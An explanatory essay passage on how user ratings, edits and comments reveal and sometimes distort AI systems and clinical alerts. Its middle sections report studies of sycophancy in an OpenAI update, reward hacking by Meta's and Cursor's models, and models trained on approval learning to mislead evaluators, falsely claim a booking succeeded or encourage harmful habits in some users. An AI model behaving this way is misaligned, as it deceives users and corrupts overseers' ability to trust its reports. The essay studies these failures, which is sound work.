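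The same postmortem shows how large a fault may have to be before it stands out in complaints. On August 5, 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Users complained about worse answers, but Anthropic found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation. On August 29, a routine change greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, and negative reports spiked. Staff didn't immediately connect the spike with the change. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

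Much the same happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three separate changes. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn too, and users found the tool forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the faults at first, and the company says that users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

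Smaller changes are easy to miss with so few ratings. In the invented example, the 66% approval ratio comes from 58 ratings and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the apparent rise to 80% could be chance. The developers in the study gave Cider Chat 200 ratings, or about 22 a week, and a weekly ratio from 22 ratings can be off by 20 points. Google could reduce this error by pooling the ratings of all its developers.

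Pooling ratings wouldn't remove the selection bias, though. With a million answers instead of 10,000, the invented assistant would get 5,800 ratings and a ratio of 66%, give or take about one point, which is still far from its accuracy of 90%.

### Checking a random sample

Checking a random sample of answers avoids the bias from selective non-response. Suppose the invented assistant's operator draws 400 of the 10,000 answers at random and has qualified people check each one against the source material, without seeing the users' ratings. If they find 40 errors, the error rate is about 10%, give or take about three percentage points. The estimate would be about the same whether users notice half of the errors or a quarter, because users' attention and annoyance don't affect which answers the operator draws.

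The checkers can also record whether the user corrected each error. If users corrected 20 of the 40, their catch rate is about 50%. With only 40 errors, that estimate could be off by 15 points, so a precise figure requires a larger sample or seeded errors.

Checkers also miss errors. If they find only 80% of them, a system that is wrong 10% of the time will appear to be wrong 8% of the time. Checkers need access to the evidence and more time than the original user had. Showing that the error rate has fallen also takes far more checks than estimating it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, the operator would need to check about 3,200 answers before the change and 3,200 after it.

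That is expensive if doctors do the checking, but most organisations can afford a few hundred checks, which are also a good test of any statistical correction. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing their own estimate with a small set of human-checked answers. The operator can still read every thumbs-down for examples of faults, as long as it counts those answers towards the error rate only if they also turn up in the random sample.

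### Acceptance, edits and rephrased questions

Software can record much of what users do without asking them for ratings. For tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types, a common measure is the share of suggestions the programmer accepts. Nam and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't work for a chat assistant, because its users often have nothing to accept. The acceptance rate also counts suggestions with unnoticed errors as successes.

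Edits are more informative than ratings because they show what the expert changed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with the doctors' actual replies and used the amount of editing as a measure of workload. Adapting the AI to each doctor's writing style reduced editing by 26%. The team has not yet studied how much time doctors spend on edits.

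The size of an edit is a poor guide to how serious the error was. For a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who complained of constant nausea, the AI drafted advice about her diet, and a doctor replaced it with a question about whether she might be pregnant. That edit is short, but it matters much more than cutting three paragraphs of pleasantries. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and needed to edit nearly all the ones they did use. When edits are that common, the supplier can learn very little from whether a draft was edited.

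Clinicians' review removes many errors, but they also leave some unedited. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of automatically transcribed notes. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

A user who asks the same question again in different words was probably unhappy with the first answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied rephrasings, corrections and requests for clarification in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Most of the later messages in long conversations contained such feedback. When their automatic detector labelled every message after the first, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the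 messages it flagged contained any. Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused.

### How noisy are user replies for training?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from these replies. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two new versions of each, one using the complaint and one from the original question alone. They trained smaller models on one set or the other. The models trained on the versions that used the complaint usually did better on a benchmark of short questions, but they did worse on a harder benchmark drawn from real users' requests, in one case scoring 31.8 against 51.7. One explanation they suggest is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, while the harder benchmark rewards following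 precise instructions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the AI judges that score such experiments. In conversations with real users, a strong model resolved 89% of complaints when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. A smaller model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better. The judge chose the revision written with feedback in 34% of the strong model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

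This objection is serious because Liu and colleagues relied on AI judges throughout, but it isn't conclusive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised single answers and didn't train a model on them. They also used an AI model to decide whether a revision had solved the problem, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

Their other experiment helps explain why comments are more useful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They planted mistakes in good answers and had the smaller model revise them with different amounts of feedback. It fixed 49% of the mistakes with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. The feedback came from the same model that had planted the mistakes, so it was based on more information than a real user would have.

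Even accurate feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may fairly complain that it isn't vegan, but the next person may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone asking the same question. The rest could still help tailor answers to individuals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains, measured user by user, from training on people's replies together with their conversation history.

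Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, already trains its Composer model on what its users do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into a reward signal, a score used in training to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The company can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error. The new version was also 10% faster, which may have pleased users by itself. The engineers call the signal noisy and say they need large batches of data to make progress.

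Composer itself also produced a kind of selective non-response. It issues commands to other tools, for instance to read a file, and the engineers at first discarded any case with an invalid command. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it hadn't written couldn't earn a bad score. The engineers noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the scoring.

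## ChatGPT in April 2025: ratings used to train the model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or unwise. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, unlike in Google's repairs to AutoCommenter, nobody checks whether a particular answer deserved its thumbs-up.

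OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its updates. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes answers to prompts, several reward signals are used to score them, and engineers train it further on those scores. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data.

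### From thumbs to a reward signal

Users never see the answers a model writes during training, so they can't rate them. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how likely users are to approve of an answer. It can then score any number of new answers. Whatever pleased the raters, including errors they didn't notice, raises the score. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

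The developer then adds the approval score to the other scores, with a weight. In an invented example, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and the other praises the plan. The main signal scores the correct answer 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval,

total score = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score

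| Weight on approval | Correct answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The agreeable answer outscores the correct one once the approval signal's weight exceeds about 29%. The correct answer scores 0.2 higher on the main signal and the agreeable one scores 0.5 higher on the approval signal, so the threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5). The threshold varies by prompt, so raising the weight makes the model agreeable on more questions.

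Two changes can also have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose thumbs ratings get 20% of the weight and another new signal that also favors agreeable answers gets 10%. The correct answer would stay ahead if only one of them were added, but adding both puts the agreeable answer ahead. OpenAI gives a similar account of the April update, in which each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

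### The launch and the rollback

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version through its standard offline tests, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their responses with those of users on the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. These users were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

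Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company gave its good quantitative results more weight than a few experts' unease and released the model.

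The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in such tests, among other things, so it was partly using thumbs-ups to judge a model trained to earn them. A test like that will not show whether users' approval is a good guide to quality.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which was more dangerous than flattery. By Sunday the company had decided that the model wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from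 late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, offer volunteers an early trial, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That is an improvement only if OpenAI measures satisfaction in a way that detects flattery. Counting daily return visits would not have stopped the flattering version, which also did well on that measure. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had turned out well might have stopped it.

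It is unclear how much of this was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that several changes may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Neither account describes a version trained without the new signal, which would be needed to settle the question.

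### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta made that comparison on its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Love reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and used it to train versions of Llama 3. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 throughout. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

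| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The method clearly increases the number of hearts, though the 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The smaller gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. According to the paper's introduction, the increase of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the version that gained 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both heart-trained versions gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the baseline (about 12.8% of the time on a set of test prompts, against 11.4%). The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so the percentage doesn't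 show how much worse the answers were for users.

The goodbyes are a clear example of reward hacking, where a model raises its score in a way its designers didn't want. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes wrote goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. Both heart-trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

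For expert work, it is more worrying that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, as the paper's appendix notes. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

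Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for approval makes its errors harder to catch. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes OpenAI's thumbs signal. The researchers trained small models on two tasks, then paid people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. On one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. On the other, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to check a program and could write and run their own tests.

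Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right went up sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from careful judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from public votes comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

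The programmers caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and about 52% of those it wrote afterward, even though they spent slightly longer on the later ones. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

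In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the checks that people had made in a pilot. The reward was therefore based on shallow checks rather than ratings, but it is a plausible stand-in for busy experts giving a thumbs-up to anything that survives a quick look. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the flawed reward rather than the training method.

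*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found worse behaviour, but its users were simulated by other AI models. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Trained on the users' ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

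The obvious remedies worked poorly. In the booking setting, an AI judge that removed harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful advice, even though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The researchers picked settings where they expected trouble, so the experiments show that these harms can happen but not how often they do. They are still a good reason to distrust average ratings, because a chatbot that harms one user in fifty can have an excellent approval ratio.

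### How much of the problem comes from ratings

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the pattern in users' ratings of over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where users had apparently already come to harm, the ratings reflected it only if the users had recognised it. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-ups than average, while those who had acted on the AI's judgement or sent messages it had written, often with signs of regret, gave far fewer.

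The study can't show that people preferred the harmful answers, because nobody saw an alternative and each rating covered a whole conversation. People who rate may also differ from people who don't. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest on 360 test prompts didn't make harmful answers much more or less common. Broader training criteria therefore seem to offset the bias in users' ratings but do little to reduce harmful answers.

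*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges this more directly. It measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, using three tests that covered factual questions, opinions and personal advice. After learning from ordinary text and example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others.

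This is good evidence that removing a thumbs signal would not produce a candid model, but weaker evidence that the signal is harmless. The models were small, and their developers trained them on prepared sets of better and worse answers, not on a stream of ratings from people using a product. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It gives a mathematical argument that training for approval increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among the model's highest-scoring answers. On that account, the model learns to flatter in earlier stages of training, and the reward determines whether it flatters more. A developer could check for this before training on approval by having the model write many answers to each prompt and seeing whether agreeable ones are over-represented among those the approval signal scores highest.

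Companies still use user feedback to train models. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback plays a central role in training, although developers now also use artificial examples based on written principles. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder when the reward comes from real users, who have work to finish and react badly when the model fails. Cursor also runs each new version through a set of tests before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues' argument is reasonable for failures that programmers notice within the hour, but it doesn't cover a subtle bug that stays in the code for months.

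### Would experts' ratings be safer?

Ratings do carry information. OpenAI still says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". At Meta, new users who gave a higher share of thumbs-downs on their first day were less likely to be active a week later. The average score from Meta's reward model also closely tracked the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95), so the company could use it to spot a version that users would like less before releasing it. Users' ratings had probably helped to cause the flattery in OpenAI's April update, but users were quick to report it once it appeared in every conversation, and their feedback helped OpenAI see within two days that the update was a mistake.

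ChatGPT's raters were the general public, and many of them were asking for personal advice. A radiologist who wants a second reading of a scan doesn't need to be called brilliant, and would probably give such an answer a lower rating. If experts favoured the agreeable answer in the invented example by only 0.1, instead of 0.5, approval could carry two-thirds of the weight before that answer ranked first. If they favoured the correct answer, it would rank first whatever weight approval carried. Some of OpenAI's own testers sensed a problem that the A/B test had missed, which is modest evidence that experts are less swayed by flattery. But the testers' job was to judge how a model behaves, which isn't what a doctor is thinking about while signing notes.

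Experts may be susceptible to other things. Wen's programmers had the relevant skill, a financial incentive and ten minutes per program, and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model's training. A doctor might be persuaded by a fluent note, a confident tone or a diagnosis that matches the one she already had in mind. The last is a form of sycophancy that doesn't feel like flattery, and it defeats the purpose of a second opinion. It is also hard to test for, because the doctor's first idea is often right, in which case the software should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which records whether each of the user's claims is valid so that a grader can separate justified agreement from sycophancy.

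None of these experiments trained a model on ratings from doctors or other professionals at work, so the size of the risk is unknown. Suppose a scribe program writes two drafts, one complete but slightly clumsy, the other smooth but missing the patient's allergy. A doctor who doesn't notice the omission will prefer the smooth draft, and a model trained on her ratings will learn to write more like it. A developer who wants to train on such ratings needs to make checks of the drafts against the recordings the main training signal, with enough weight to override the ratings when the two disagree.

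## Hospital software: clinicians' comments on alerts and AI summaries

A clinical alert is a message that appears in a patient's electronic record when the data there match a preset rule. For example, a rule might suggest a potassium supplement when a patient takes the heart drug digoxin and has a low potassium level. Some alerts appear at the side of the screen, while interruptive ones stop the doctor's work until she accepts or overrides them. Many have a box where she can type her reason for overriding.

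Only some of the comments people type are about faults in the software. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood pressure alert for kidney patients, users typed 98 comments on 1,243 alerts. In some, they disagreed with the recommendation or complained about the interruption, but in others they explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another physician should decide.

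Doctors override most alerts. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which doctors accepted only 4% to 11% of the alerts about their orders. It also cites evidence that clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing inappropriate ones, which is how alert fatigue develops. A clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* gave the example of opioids, which commonly cause itching. Staff had long ago recorded the itching as an allergy, so every opioid order now brings up an allergy warning. A doctor who has dismissed dozens of these may also dismiss the one for a patient with a real allergy.

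### Angry comments and broken rules

A student at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, was reading the comments clinicians left when they overrode alerts and noticed that some were furious. The alerts behind several of those comments were faulty. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested whether a hospital could find broken alert rules systematically by reading override comments. They selected the 120 rules with at least ten override comments in nearly two years of records and sampled up to 50 comments for each, 4,868 in all. One researcher checked the comments against the patients' charts and the rules' logic, and a second reviewed the first's conclusions.

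They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared when it shouldn't have under the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for important information in the chart. Together these made up 27% of the 282 rules in use. The true share may be higher, since nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But because one stray alert was enough to class a rule as broken, the figure doesn't show how many of the alerts doctors saw were wrong.

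The faults were often simple. The digoxin alert appeared whenever the potassium field held a word, such as "hemolyzed" (for a damaged blood sample), instead of a number. Fixing this cut the alert's weekly appearances from 977 to 474. Another alert recommended a beta blocker for heart patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a different class. The comments on it included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". A third recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, even those using it only as eye drops. The team fixed this rule too, but the number of alerts didn't fall significantly, so alert volume can be a poor measure of whether a fix was worthwhile.

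Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to find faulty rules at hospitals that can't read every comment. Ranking the rules by how often they drew comments put only 8 faulty ones in the top 20, compared with about 12 expected from a random order. Ranking them by the share of comments whose wording and punctuation showed irritation put 16 there. A classifier trained on comments that a researcher had labelled by hand found 17, but took much more work. The wording of the comments was a much better guide than their number, probably because many comments are routine explanations of a clinical decision. Since the comments averaged only 25 characters, Partners decided to have staff read all of them every day, with the cranky ones highlighted.

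### Alerts that fail to appear

Hospitals rely heavily on users to find these faults. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who are responsible for their hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 had experienced malfunctions in alerts or similar tools, and 24 had learned of some from users. Only 9 had found any through ongoing testing and 6 through performance reports. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the proportions may not hold for hospitals in general. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, staff who run clinical software in Australia also said that errors were hard to detect unless clinicians reported them.

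Users are good at reporting alerts that shouldn't appear. When a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston produced a flood of wrong reminders, including one for a healthy two-month-old boy to have a mammogram, many users complained immediately.

Clinicians are much worse at reporting alerts that fail to appear. In November 2009 somebody changed the hospital's internal code for amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, without updating the rule that reminded doctors to order thyroid tests. The reminder still worked for patients already on the drug but not for new ones, so the alerts dwindled. The hospital found out in February 2013, when a researcher happened to demonstrate the reminder and it didn't appear. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts had gone missing by then. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead failed for 850 days, and the researchers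 discovered the gap only when they graphed old alert counts.

A doctor who forgets the test because no reminder came has made what Skitka called an error of omission, and she has nothing to report. Monitoring the number of alerts can catch a sudden fall, but it misses a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because the count never changes. Override comments can expose such a rule if it produces unwanted alerts. Neither check would catch a rule that has never produced an alert, so somebody has to test it on a made-up patient who should trigger it.

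### Ratings and comments inside the alert

Override boxes exist mainly to document decisions. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* reports on two health systems, Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, that added a separate channel for feedback. Each alert displayed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opened a comment window, and the software attached the details of the patient and the alert. The figures cover January 2019 to June 2022.

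| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Ratings | 6,028 (0.03%) | 767 (0.003%) |
| Feedback comments | 2,033 (0.01%) | 606 (0.002%) |
| Override comments | 393,444 (1.8%) | 229,826 (0.9%) |
| Positive share of ratings | 26% | 14.5% |

Even at Mass General Brigham, users rated only about one alert in 3,500, far below the 0.6% rate for Google's coding assistant. Vanderbilt designed its system to record a rating only when the user also left a comment, while Mass General Brigham also kept ratings without comments. People with a complaint are probably more willing to type, so the gap in positive ratings between the two hospitals doesn't show that Vanderbilt had worse alerts.

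About two-thirds of the ratings at Mass General Brigham came without a comment, and the team didn't investigate them. A frown rating without a comment could be about the alert, the whole record system or the clinician's mood. The team investigated every comment, usually by reading the patient's chart, and sometimes contacted the person who wrote it.

The paper gives four examples of repairs. In one, staff had loosened a rule about a type of antidepressant so that they could take a screenshot, then moved the loosened rule into the live system by mistake. The alert appeared for every adult patient. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, well before the help desk reported the problem, and the team fixed it within four hours. In another, a single override comment ("already received beta blocker") led to the discovery that a different rule omitted carvedilol, a beta blocker.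 Adding the drug reduced the number of those alerts by 97%. The team also switched off an alert at a small hospital where it appeared for every patient and served no purpose.

The fourth repair concerned alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Users kept saying that their patients weren't septic and that they couldn't see why the alerts had appeared. The team added the vital signs and laboratory results behind each alert. The alerts appeared as often as before, and clinicians seemed to prefer the new version, though the evidence is anecdotal. The study didn't measure whether they treated sepsis sooner. Better explanations could help doctors dismiss some false alarms but could also lead them to accept others.

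Comment boxes can also cause problems. When an alert warned that a patient due for an MRI scan had a metal implant, some clinicians typed "please discuss with patient" as their override comment. The MRI staff never see those comments, so a clinician could wrongly believe she had passed on a warning. Other users typed their passwords into the box. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals entered text for fewer than 0.5% of overridden drug alerts, and that 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

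Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, in *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, tried two ways of collecting feedback on alerts from hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients. A five-question survey attached to seven alerts collected 72 responses between July and October 2024. The health system then switched to its software vendor's feedback tool, which was used on about 400 alerts and had collected 1,956 responses by late March 2025.

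The vendor's tool collected far more responses than the survey, but it also covered far more alerts. The survey got about ten responses per alert in three months, while the vendor's tool got about five in nearly six months. This comparison is also unfair, because the team had chosen high-priority alerts for the survey. Neither tool's response rate can be calculated without knowing how often each alert appeared. Average ratings were mostly between 1.4 and 2.2 out of 5, and 43% of responses had no numerical rating. A jump in unrated responses helped the team find and fix a new alert soon after its release. The results cover the volume and content of the feedback, but not doctors' decisions or patients' health.

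### Cutting the number of alerts

Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio set out to reduce interruptive alerts. Chaparro and colleagues found that 25 of nearly 170 alerts accounted for 90% of the interruptions, so they began with those. They combined data on who received each alert with the reasons people typed when overriding it. One alert had appeared several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only after a nurse filled in certain documentation, a requirement missing from the alert's text. Other alerts went to radiologists and pathologists, who count as physicians in the software but often couldn't take the recommended action.

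By October 2018 the hospital had cut interruptive alerts from 7,250 a week to 4,400, a fall of 39%. The override comments contributed to that fall, along with the usage data and rewording the alerts. The team added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its alerts in early 2019, too late to have contributed.

Hospitals can reduce alerts by switching some off, much as Google did with AutoCommenter's less popular comments. Chaparro's team sensibly checked the effects of their changes. After removing a reminder to review patients' tobacco history, they tracked how often staff still reviewed it. They also made a reminder to sign admission orders less insistent and tracked whether doctors signed within 24 hours. These checks go beyond counting alerts, but they measure whether staff completed a task, not whether patients did better. Chaparro and colleagues call for research on patient care. It would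 also be useful to know whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, since that is the main reason to cut the others.

### What AI summaries leave out

Once someone finds the fault in an alert rule, correcting it helps every later patient. But a language model writes each chart summary afresh, so a complaint about one summary may not reveal anything an engineer can correct.

Kahl et al. studied 10 physicians' written feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. Positive feedback was the most common kind, with 71 instances. The physicians also reported 46 omissions, 20 cases of confusing content and 5 hallucinations (statements the model made up). Another 27 reports concerned limits on how much text the model could handle, which could cause omissions. The physicians found the tool acceptable for clinical use.

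TechTarget reports a similar pattern for AI-drafted discharge summaries, which explain a hospital stay to a patient's next doctor. Physicians flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The detailed safety feedback covered 100 summaries from a study of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

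Omissions appear to be much more common than hallucinations, and the real gap may be wider because omissions are harder to notice. A doctor who sees a false diabetes diagnosis in a summary can question it, but to find a blood clot from six years ago that the summary left out, she would have to read the chart, which the tool is supposed to save her from doing. If physicians notice 80% of hallucinations but only 40% of omissions, for example, the 5 reported hallucinations and 46 reported omissions would correspond to about 6 hallucinations and 115 omissions.

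The discharge study described its omissions as "identifiable during physician review", but this offers limited reassurance because physicians could flag only the omissions they noticed. Any who had treated the patient themselves were also well placed to notice gaps, while a doctor reading an unfamiliar patient's chart summary has much less to compare it with.

Satisfaction surveys are even less likely to reveal omissions. In *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* (2025), a Google-funded study of a tool that searches and summarises records, 86% of respondents were satisfied and 91% said it felt faster than the old system, but the study didn't test whether the summaries were complete. To test that, a clinician could read the chart first, list the facts the next doctor will need, and only then look at the summary. This is slow, but checking a few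 dozen charts this way would reveal omissions that nobody had complained about.

Comments can still show which parts of a summary cause trouble. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, by Liang, Colston and colleagues, describes a two-month pilot at Stanford Medicine in which 26 clinicians generated 783 chart summaries and commented on 124 of them (16%). Reading and sorting comments by hand is slow, so the team used a second language model to split them into 331 pieces and label each by topic and as positive or negative. Clinicians reviewed and refined the set of topics.

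Clinicians liked the citations and the list of who was caring for the patient, but were less happy with how the tool handled time and organised information. These details are more useful to an engineer than the overall result that 62% of the feedback called the summaries helpful and free of errors. The model that sorted the feedback sometimes created two labels for the same topic, which can split complaints about one serious problem into two smaller groups.

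### Complaints that conflict

Some complaints reflect differing preferences rather than a fault. Trip Database runs AskTrip, which uses AI to answer clinicians' questions from published research. In 2026, Trip Database reviewed hundreds of pieces of feedback on AskTrip, about 15% of which were low ratings. A common complaint was that answers drifted from the question into a general discussion of the topic, but about a third of users wanted longer, more detailed answers.

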